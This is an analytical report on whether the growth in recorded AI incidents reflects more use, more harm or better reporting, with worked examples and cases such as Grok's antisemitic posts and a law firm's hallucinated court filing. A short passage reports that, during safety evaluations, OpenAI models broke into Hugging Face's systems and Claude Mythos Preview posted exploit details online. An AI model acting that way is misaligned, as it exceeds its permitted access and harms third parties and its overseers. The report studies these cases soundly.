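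Researchers can compare two years without knowing p, provided p stays the same. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harmful events in one year and 15,500 in the next, and an archive records 2 per cent of them each year. The archive gains 200 entries and then 310. Both numbers are far too low, but the growth of 55 per cent is correct. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods, because a stable bias cancels out as long as researchers measure in the same way both times. The bias doesn't cancel out if p changes. If harmful events stay at 10,000 a year and p rises from 2 to 3.1 per cent, the archive gains the same 200 and 310 entries.

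Small changes could add up to a rise of that size without anyone noticing. If each of the six filters between a harmful event and an entry lets through 54 per cent of events instead of 50, the share of events that become entries rises by 59 per cent.

The average share of harmful events that gets recorded, p, can rise even if reporting habits stay the same. Suppose an archive records half of all robotaxi crashes and one in 1,000 wrongly refused loans. In a year with 100 crashes and 1,000 refused loans, it gains 51 entries. The next year there are 150 crashes and another 1,000 refused loans, and it gains 76. Harmful events rose by less than 5 per cent but entries rose by almost half, because crashes, which are more likely to make the news, were a larger share of the events.

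### What has changed in who notices and who writes

People have become quicker to blame AI. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed a fraud in Kocaeli, Türkiye, in which criminals hijacked WhatsApp accounts and used AI to imitate the owners' writing when asking their contacts for money. A few years ago, a local reporter would probably have called this hacking. If police and journalists now ask about AI in every such case, more frauds will be recorded as AI incidents, including some in which a person wrote the messages.

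AI is also newsworthy enough that minor harms become stories. AIM, for example, listed an incident in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. Lawsuits also make incidents more likely to be recorded, since they can put a chatbot's messages into a court file that reporters can read. The AIID editors' searches in languages they had neglected have the same effect.

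The archives can also draw attention to AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes how an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The article's readers may recognise deepfakes more easily, and some may report them.

Other changes lower p. A harm that happens every day stops being news, and Trout and colleagues suspect this is already happening with AI. It has happened with other technology. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that robots were among the most prominent subjects of its reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robot incidents then fell considerably while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, which the analysis attributes to a shift in journalists' interests. Mengesha and colleagues add that some harms, such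 as sexual deepfakes made without consent, have become too common to record case by case.

AI's part in a harm can also become harder to see. A customer who knows when she is talking to a chatbot may not know that her insurer's claims software now uses a language model. And the AIID's editors have limited time. If harmful events doubled but the editors could process only as many entries as before, the share of events recorded (p) would halve and the count would stay flat.

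The AIID depends on a few people for many of its reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of submitters had each sent in hundreds of reports, while most had sent in only one. The top submitters were current or former editors. If one of them changed jobs, that could affect the count more than gaining a hundred new readers would.

In their data, the number of reports per new incident also fell. In March 2025 the archive held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or 4.9 reports per incident. By October it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, so it had gained only about 2.3 reports for each new incident. This is partly because newer incidents have had less time to attract follow-up articles. The drop might also mean that editors now find more obscure cases, which would raise p, or that the press covers each incident less, which would lower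 it.

### When the record and the harm moved in opposite directions

Driverless cars in California show how quickly the chance that an incident is recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can change. In October 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise reportedly dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collision reports to the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the six months before the suspension with the six months after, and found slightly more driverless-car incidents in the AIID afterwards. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the AIID didn't reflect the fall in collisions. The paper attributes this to a surge in media coverage.

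Quiet periods in the AIID are misleading too. California received at least one collision report in every month from January 2019 to early 2025, but the AIID had no driverless-car incident in 54 per cent of the months the paper compared. The paper also sorted the months of each record into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

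### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD has tried to allow for the growth in news coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) reports that the monthly average in AIM rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, while incidents held steady or fell as a share of AI news.

The OECD estimates that there are about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. At that rate, 324 entries a month are roughly 1 per cent of these events. The share would have been the same in 2022 if there were only about 280 AI news events a day then.

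Measuring incidents as a share of AI news removes some false growth. If AIM's article supplier adds a thousand newspapers to its feed, AIM will find more incidents, but also more articles about product launches and company results, so the share needn't change. The same applies if newspapers hire more AI reporters who cover the same mix of subjects.

The formula from the start of the report shows what the division leaves unresolved. If M is the number of AI news events, the share is

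N / M = (E × h × p) / M

A constant share means only that the product of AI use, the harm rate and the probability of recording an incident grew as fast as AI news. The harm rate was constant only if AI news grew exactly as fast as the product of use and recording probability. From the same chart, someone who treats news as a measure of attention could conclude that better reporting explains the whole rise since 2022, while someone who treats it as a measure of use could attribute the whole rise to increased use.

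News coverage is a poor measure of how much people use AI. A hospital may start transcribing every appointment with AI and never appear in a newspaper, and a fall in technology shares can produce thousands of articles without anyone using AI more. The growth rates also differ, since a constant share implies that AI news grew about 3.5-fold in three years, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold in one year.

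The share of AI news events that are incidents is also a poor measure of attention to harm. Suppose 30 of 1,000 AI news events are incidents. The next year, a boom in data-centre construction adds 500 business stories, and the number of incidents rises to 36. The share falls from 3 to 2.4 per cent, even though reporters covered more incidents and may have been just as alert to them.

Some AIM entries are general AI news. The hazards it listed in November 2026 included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The number of such entries will tend to grow with AI news regardless of how much harm occurs, so the share looks steadier than it would if AIM counted only harmful events.

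The OECD study also sorts the stories into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A declining share doesn't mean fewer incidents. If 100 of 500 stories are about privacy and the number of deepfake stories then rises by 200, privacy's share falls from 20 to 14 per cent even though the number of privacy stories hasn't changed.

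AIM's recent totals are another reason for caution. Its archive grew by almost 60 entries a day in late September 2026, but by only about 23 a day from early October to 10 November and about 28 a day from then until 1 December, when the OECD showed about 19,533 entries. Harm from AI is unlikely to have halved in a few weeks, so the September burst more likely came from the OECD adding older entries, or from a temporary change in how the software sorted the news.

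### Correcting for entries still to come

Recent months always look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not yet been added to the AIID. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and estimate the missing cases from past reporting delays, a method called nowcasting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, published in April 2026, applies this method to the AIID.

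Here is an invented example. An archive has usually entered 40 per cent of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 70 per cent a month later, 90 per cent after two months and all of them after three. At the end of June, an analyst divides each month's count by the share that has normally arrived:

| Month of the incidents | Entries by the end of June | Share that has normally arrived | Corrected count |
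|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| April | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| May | 28 | 70% | 40 |
| June | 16 | 40% | 40 |

The raw counts suggest that incidents fell by 60 per cent in three months, but the corrected ones show no change.

The method fails if the delay changes. Suppose new volunteers speed up the work, so that 60 per cent of June's incidents reach the archive by the end of the month. The archive then has 24 entries for June, and dividing by the old 40 per cent gives 60 instead of 40, a false rise of 50 per cent. The paper lists delays that change over time as a problem for future research. The correction also cannot recover incidents that never reach the archive. If 400 harmful events occurred each month in the example, the corrected count would still be 40.

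The paper found that half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported within a day, and 97.7 per cent within four months. It therefore corrected the last four months of its data, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. Driverless-car incidents took 170 days on average to be reported, but a few very late discoveries pull up that average. The curve the paper fitted to the delays implies that half took less than about 17 days.

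These delays look too short to be typical of the whole archive. Of the 148 incidents the AIID added between May and July 2026, 41 dated from 2025, so at least 28 per cent were four or more months old when added. The difference may be partly because deepfakes reach the news quickly. The paper also measures the delay from the event date to the report date. If the report date is the day an article appeared, the delay excludes the time before a volunteer or editor found the article.

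A simpler check is to compare the yearly totals after similar delays. The 2024 total had grown from 233 to 265 by July 2025. Adding those 41 incidents to the 362 for 2025 gives at least 403 by the end of July 2026. The rise from 265 to 403 is 52 per cent, almost the same as the original 55 per cent. If the sources assigned incidents to years in the same way, late entries explain very little of the growth between the two years.

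### Search interest as a measure of attention

To allow for public attention, the same paper used Google searches for the word "deepfake". It modelled the expected number of incidents in a month as

expected incidents = exposure × exp(a + b₁t + b₂t² + 0.633s)

Exposure is the paper's estimate of how many deepfake tools are available, t is time, and s is search interest, measured in standard deviations from its average. One standard deviation is about 24 points on Google's scale from 0 to 100. Since exp(0.633) is 1.88, a month with search interest 24 points higher would have 88 per cent more recorded incidents, with exposure and time held constant.

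If this estimate were right, a rise of 17 points in search interest would raise the count by 55 per cent. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a 15 per cent decrease in incidents to a fourfold increase, so attention might have no effect.

Incidents can also cause searches, as when deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024 and people looked up the word "deepfake". Adjusting incident counts for searches then removes some of the real harm along with the extra reporting. Searches for the English word are also a weak measure of attention in Serbia or Kosovo, where the AIID's editors have recently looked for incidents.

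From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But in one version of the analysis, which divides the data into five periods, the adjusted level for those months was close to the long-run average, mainly because the estimated availability of tools had grown so much.

### Lessons from hospitals and aviation

Safety researchers learned decades ago that more reports can mean better reporting. In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that, across eight units, she instead found higher detected error rates where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit.

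Sicker patients didn't explain the result. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, then observed the units and interviewed nurses. He found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some units and kept quiet in others, largely depending on how the manager behaved. Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors occur (h in the report's formula) and how willing people are to report them (p).

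Better reporting alone could greatly increase the number of incidents hospitals record. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*, a study of care around surgery, cites estimates that incident reports capture 4 to 50 per cent of harmful events. A hospital that moved from 4 to 50 per cent would report 12.5 times as many events with no change in harm. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, a medical journal article, calls monthly incident counts largely uninformative, except as a guide to how willing staff are to report. It cites Charles Billings, who ran NASA's reporting system for aviation and considered counting incidents largely a waste of time.

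According to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, English regulators used rates of reported incidents to compare hospitals' safety. Under such a system, a hospital can look safer by reporting fewer incidents.

Publicity has a similar effect on reports of drug side effects. If a newspaper warns that a pill causes headaches, patients who ignored their headaches last month may now blame the pill and tell their doctor. Reports surge even though the pill hasn't changed. Aviation reporting systems deliberately publicise hazards so that more people look for them. This gives investigators more cases to learn from, but it makes the trend in reports useless as a measure of danger.

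The lesson about publicity applies directly to AI, because journalists and volunteers do most of the reporting, while the lesson about staff applies mainly to companies' own records. When nurses no longer fear punishment, they report more errors to their hospital, and the hospital's count goes up. If engineers likewise report more incidents to their managers, the AIID's count won't rise unless the company or someone else makes those incidents public.

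Richards and colleagues found that, since the AIID began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had received one from a developer or deployer. A rise in a hospital's reports can be a good sign because it can mean that staff have become more open about errors. A rise in the AIID's count is little evidence that companies have become more open, because it may reflect curious reporters, diligent editors or more harm.

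### How much of the rise reporting could explain

The effects of a few changes in reporting can be roughly estimated. Late entries account for about three percentage points of the 55 per cent rise. The search of Kosovo's news supplied about a tenth of the incidents that the AIID added in the summer of 2026. If similar searches had supplied a tenth of the 2025 total and none of the 2024 total, the rise without them would have been about 40 per cent, and new searches would account for roughly a quarter of the growth. This assumption probably overstates the effect of new searches, because editors also looked for neglected incidents before 2025.

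The effects of press attention and of people's readiness to blame AI could be larger, but nobody has measured them across the archive. On arithmetic alone, better reporting could explain the entire rise. However, use also grew, so this explanation requires AI to have become much safer. The table gives the harm rate in 2025 as a multiple of its 2024 level, for three of the earlier estimates of growth in use:

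| Change in recording probability | If use grew 1.57-fold (Canadian businesses) | If use grew 2.7-fold (ChatGPT's weekly users) | If use grew 5.8-fold (messages to ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.97 | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Up 55 per cent | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Doubled | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

If p rose by 55 per cent, AI did less harm per use in 2025 on every measure of use. The harm rate could have risen only if p fell, and the faster use grew, the more p would have had to fall. If use grew 1.57-fold, a fall of 1 or 2 per cent would have been enough. If use grew 2.7-fold, p would have had to fall by more than 43 per cent, and if use grew 5.8-fold, by more than 73 per cent.

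No current data can show which row is right, or even whether p rose or fell. To find out, researchers would need to compare the archive with a list of harmful events compiled the same way in both years and without relying on the press. California has such a list for driverless-car collisions, but nobody has one for chatbot advice, deepfake fraud or refused loans.

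## Whether missing checks cause incidents

Even if use and reporting have both grown, companies may also have become worse at catching faults before they reach the public. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue for a version of this explanation in *The Watchtower Imperative*. They see the rise in recorded incidents, from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, as a sign of a "widening gap between deployment pace and assurance capacity", meaning that companies put AI into use faster than anyone can make sure it is safe.

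### The case that deployment has outrun checking

A company can fall behind on testing without dropping any checks. If its testers can handle 10 products a year and it starts launching 30, then 20 go out untested.

Tests can also become inadequate when the users change. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test their systems with a typical adult in mind, while many users are children, teenagers or old people. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a suggestion most adults would have ignored. If a chatbot's users were mostly office workers in 2023 but included many teenagers by 2025, its harm rate could rise even though the model and tests stayed the same.

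Williams and Scurrell, who both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, give three reasons why a company's own tests miss such faults. The company wants to launch, so it tends to design tests that confirm the product is ready. Its testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who recognise manipulation that a child would take for friendly conversation. It also tests before launch, but users and attackers keep changing afterwards. The two researchers cite a survey which found that fewer than half of organisations, and 9 per cent of small firms, actively monitor the AI they have in use. Williams and Scurrell want independent bodies to do the testing and monitoring.

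These figures describe a single point in time, so they can't show that the gap has widened. Surveys suggest that checks before deployment became more common in 2025, though the number of unchecked systems may have grown too. Williams and Scurrell also cite an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but that could reflect more attackers rather than weaker defences.

### Who could have prevented the recorded incidents

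A missing check can explain an incident only if someone could have run it. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. He did not assign responsibility, so the last column of the table below is this report's judgement, based on the kind of harm in each group.

| Group | Entries | Who could usually have run the relevant check |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | The maker of the tool, or the platform that carried the fake |
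| Political and civic influence operations | 25 | The maker of the tool, or the platform |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | The maker of the tool |
| Other misuse of synthetic media and identities | 12 | The maker of the tool |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | The deployer |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | The developer, which often runs the system too |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | The developer |
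| AI agents and cyber security | 11 | The developer or the deployer, depending on the case |
| Civil rights and automated institutional decisions | 8 | The deployer |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | The deployer |

The first four groups contain 76 entries, or 51 per cent. In most of these entries, a person used a working tool to do harm on purpose, and no amount of caution at an ordinary bank or hospital would have prevented it. Exceptions include a case in which police in Spokane, Washington, reportedly circulated an AI-generated picture of an injured dog as a real photograph. The deployer is the obvious party to check in only 32 entries, or 22 per cent.

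Atherton's groups do not measure frequency. Without the 15 entries from Kosovo, all in the first two groups, the combined share of the first four drops from 51 to 46 per cent.

An older analysis of the archive also suggests that checks at ordinary businesses could have prevented only some of the incidents. Richards and colleagues found that the same organisation developed and deployed the system in almost 45 per cent of 962 incidents, and about two thirds of those involved a big technology company. In another 9.4 per cent, nobody had identified the developer or the deployer, and four fifths of these involved deepfakes.

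The share of incidents that somebody caused intentionally also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses software to classify the AIID's entries. The share due to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell, but the number of such incidents may still have risen, because the total grew from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If their share had fallen from 40 to 30 per cent between those two years, for example, their number would have risen from 93 to 109.

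Developers can prevent some deliberate misuse. Before releasing an image generator, a developer can ask it to undress people in ordinary photographs and block the kinds of requests that succeed. In one of Atherton's entries, X users asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the redactions from photographs of women and children in the Epstein files, and it reportedly generated images. But a fraudster turned away by one voice-cloning service can try another. A check at one company may therefore shift harm to a competitor's tool, and total harm falls only if safeguards cover most of the tools that fraudsters can easily get.

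Safety checks can also cause incidents. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an evaluation at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit on public websites. Both incidents are in the same batch of entries.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. Under these instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending the politically correct, and was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok produced more of it. The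 update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the replies.

xAI had also made a deliberate change a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend it told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Stanford HAI attributes the posts to an update that relaxed safety filters, which sounds more like a choice than an accident.

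Either way, the most useful check would have been a regression test, in which developers run the same inputs before and after each change and compare the results. *AI Model Validation Group*, a page from the staff handbook of the software company GitLab, describes a system that lets developers do this with every change to code or prompts. For Grok, the inputs could have been a few hundred threads from X, including hateful ones.

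Such a test would probably have caught the fault. xAI later found the responsible lines by running experiments that it could have run before the update. The bad replies were also frequent. Even if only one reply in 100 to such threads had been antisemitic, a test on 300 threads would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

A careless test could still have missed the problem. Grok was copying the posts around it, so polite questions in an empty chat window might have produced polite answers. The test also had to cover the finished product, because the old instructions came back through a change elsewhere in the code. A rule requiring approval for prompt edits might not have applied to that change.

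xAI had promised a rule of that kind two months earlier. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial in May, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed, recalls that xAI then promised measures to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. The signatories asked which tests xAI ran before updates, and whether any of them looked for antisemitism.

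The February draft of xAI's written risk policy, *RMF Draft* (2025), covered two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and applied only to future models. The version issued six weeks after the posts (xAI, 2025) kept both categories, though it also discussed wider operational and societal risks. An accidental change that makes a chatbot abusive fits neither category well. Yet a company with such a document could truthfully say in a survey that it had formalised its approach to AI risk.

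The danger was not new either. In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than 24 hours after its release.

A test would have prevented the posts only if xAI had acted on the result. The company wanted a provocative chatbot, and it later released a model that scored worse than its predecessor on an honesty test. But it switched off Grok's replies within a day, so it would probably have held back an update it knew would make Grok praise Hitler.

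### A law firm that had the policies

Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm behind the faulty bankruptcy motion of April 2026, has more than 900 lawyers and advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI. It also had formal safeguards for its own use of AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracks whether they do. In its office manual, the firm also instructs them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

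The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted Sullivan & Cromwell's errors. In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that its separate citation review had also missed the errors. There were roughly 40 corrections across several documents, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). The errors included quotations that don't appear in the cited cases, but some were ordinary human mistakes.

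The firm needed someone to open each cited case and compare it with the motion, which would almost certainly have exposed the false quotations. Testing the software before deployment would have helped much less, because it would have shown only that the software sometimes invents things, which the firm already assumed in its manual.

This matters for the weaker-controls explanation because errors in formal records are the largest group of incidents in which the deployer could have acted. Eleven of the 19 entries concern court filings or rulings, including one about an earlier brief from Boies Schiller. US judges have sanctioned lawyers in dozens of cases for failing to vet AI output (Insurance Journal, 2026). If other firms are like Sullivan & Cromwell, these incidents will fall little as more companies adopt AI policies.

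Better software could make the problem worse. Above the Law suggests that lawyers review a polished draft less strictly than one they have worked on from the start. Suppose a junior lawyer's draft contains ten errors and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, so one reaches the court. An AI draft contains only five, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches 60 per cent, so two reach the court. The review has become less effective, although the firm's policy and reviewer are the same.

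### Systems that pass tests and still harm children

Model tests would also have missed many of the failures that harm children, according to Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could credibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The researchers gave each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm:

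| Primary failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% | Breaking the norms of the setting, such as age-appropriateness (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| The model's technical performance | 196 | 15% | Unreliable behaviour (128) |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

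Three of their cases show how a system can do harm even if its model tests well.

At a high school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one bag in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about once a week at a school that scans 2,000 bags a day. Jiao and colleagues attribute the severity of the real case to the procedure around the detector, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before the armed response.

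A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. Safety tests usually grade one reply at a time, but a long relationship can become dangerous even if no single reply breaks a rule.

In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used it, so no age check or warning aimed at users could have protected them.

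Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. Their cases make this plausible, but they didn't record which tests each system had passed, so the study doesn't show how often this happens. Different tests could also have caught some failures seen in deployment. Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and a tester could have discovered this by opening such an account. The researchers want child-specific assessments before schools and youth transport services use AI. Their results therefore support Williams and Scurrell's complaint that developers test for the wrong user more than they support the idea that testing is useless.

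The classification of incidents by failure type is uncertain. The coders' agreement on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders had the most trouble separating broken norms from breaches of regulation, and malicious use from improper use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals may be more reliable than the individual types.

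### What companies say their policies achieve

In the joint survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, 25 per cent of respondents said responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents at their organisation, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Another 20 per cent reported no significant effect.

Some of the increase came from more organisations having policies. Among organisations with policies, the share reporting fewer incidents rose from about 22 to 28 per cent, an increase of six points instead of eight.

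The 25 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 8 per cent of organisations had an incident in either year, because an organisation with no incidents can't go on to have fewer. Some respondents may have been thinking of earlier years, or of failures too small to count as incidents elsewhere in the survey. Others may have meant that the policies had prevented incidents, though they could only have been guessing. The published answer options also included a fall in incidents but not a rise, so respondents whose organisations had more incidents after adopting a policy could not report that.

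### Comparing companies with and without checks

A comparison of incident rates at companies with and without checks would be better evidence, but it is easy to get wrong. The commonest mistake is to look only at companies where something went wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have a data breach involving AI, and 80 of the 100 had no controls on who could use their AI tools. A headline that 80 per cent of breached companies lacked controls would make the controls sound vital. Whether they made any difference depends on the other 900 companies:

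| Share of the 900 other companies without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 9% | 31% |

The headline is true in all three rows. In the first, companies without controls have more than three times the breach rate of companies with them. In the second, the rates are the same, and in the third, companies with controls have a much higher breach rate.

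Companies often introduce checks after an incident, so the third row wouldn't prove that controls cause breaches. Suppose none of 100 companies checks its AI, and 20 of them have an incident. Fifteen of those 20 then start checking, as do eight of the other 80. In a survey the following year, 65 per cent of the companies with checks would report a past incident, compared with 6 per cent of those without, even though every incident happened before any company had checks. Researchers would need to know whether each company's checks came before or after its incident.

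Companies that check their AI also find more of its failures, as a grocer would if it started logging its chatbot's conversations. A fair comparison therefore needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what the company detects, such as injuries in hospital records. It also needs to compare similar companies, because large businesses run both more checks and more AI systems, which makes checks look less effective. Checks can also look more effective than they are if the companies that run them also train their staff better and avoid risky uses of AI.

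### How incidents can rise while checks improve

A hypothetical example shows how much checks could change the yearly incident count. Suppose companies have 1,000 AI deployments in the first year and 2,000 in the second, and that each would cause one incident on average if nobody checked it. Companies check 30 per cent of deployments in the first year and 60 per cent in the second. Suppose also that 40 per cent of incidents are preventable by checks, since the rest involve things like deliberate misuse, and that checks catch 40 per cent of the preventable ones. A check therefore reduces a deployment's expected incidents by 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent.

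First year: 700 + 300 × 0.84 = 952 incidents

Second year: 800 + 1,200 × 0.84 = 1,808 incidents

The number of incidents has risen by 90 per cent, although the share of checked deployments has doubled. The harm rate has fallen by only 5 per cent.

Williams and Scurrell's gap widens in this example because the number of unchecked deployments grows from 700 to 800. Checking those deployments would have prevented 112 incidents in the first year and 128 in the second, so missing checks account for only 16 of the 856 additional incidents.

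Other assumptions give different results:

| What changes between the two years | First year | Second year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use doubles and the share checked rises from 30% to 60% | 952 | 1,808 | 90% |
| The same, but checks catch 90% of preventable incidents in both years | 892 | 1,568 | 76% |
| Use doubles and the share checked stays at 30% | 952 | 1,904 | 100% |
| Use doubles and companies stop checking altogether | 952 | 2,000 | 110% |
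| Use doubles and every deployment gets a perfect check in the second year | 952 | 1,200 | 26% |
| Use stays the same and companies stop checking altogether | 952 | 1,000 | 5% |

In the last row, a complete collapse of checking raises the count by only 5 per cent, because checks were uncommon and not very effective beforehand. Such a collapse could produce the AIID's 55 per cent rise without any growth in use only if companies had run perfect checks on about 89 per cent of deployments in 2024 and none in 2025. No survey suggests a drop close to that size.

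These results depend heavily on the assumption that every deployment is equally risky. Suppose one popular image generator causes 100 of the 952 incidents in the first year. If its developer removes the safeguards and its incidents triple, the total rises by 21 per cent, even though only one of 1,000 deployments has changed. Weaker controls on a few widely used tools could therefore contribute much more to the rise than weaker controls at thousands of ordinary businesses.
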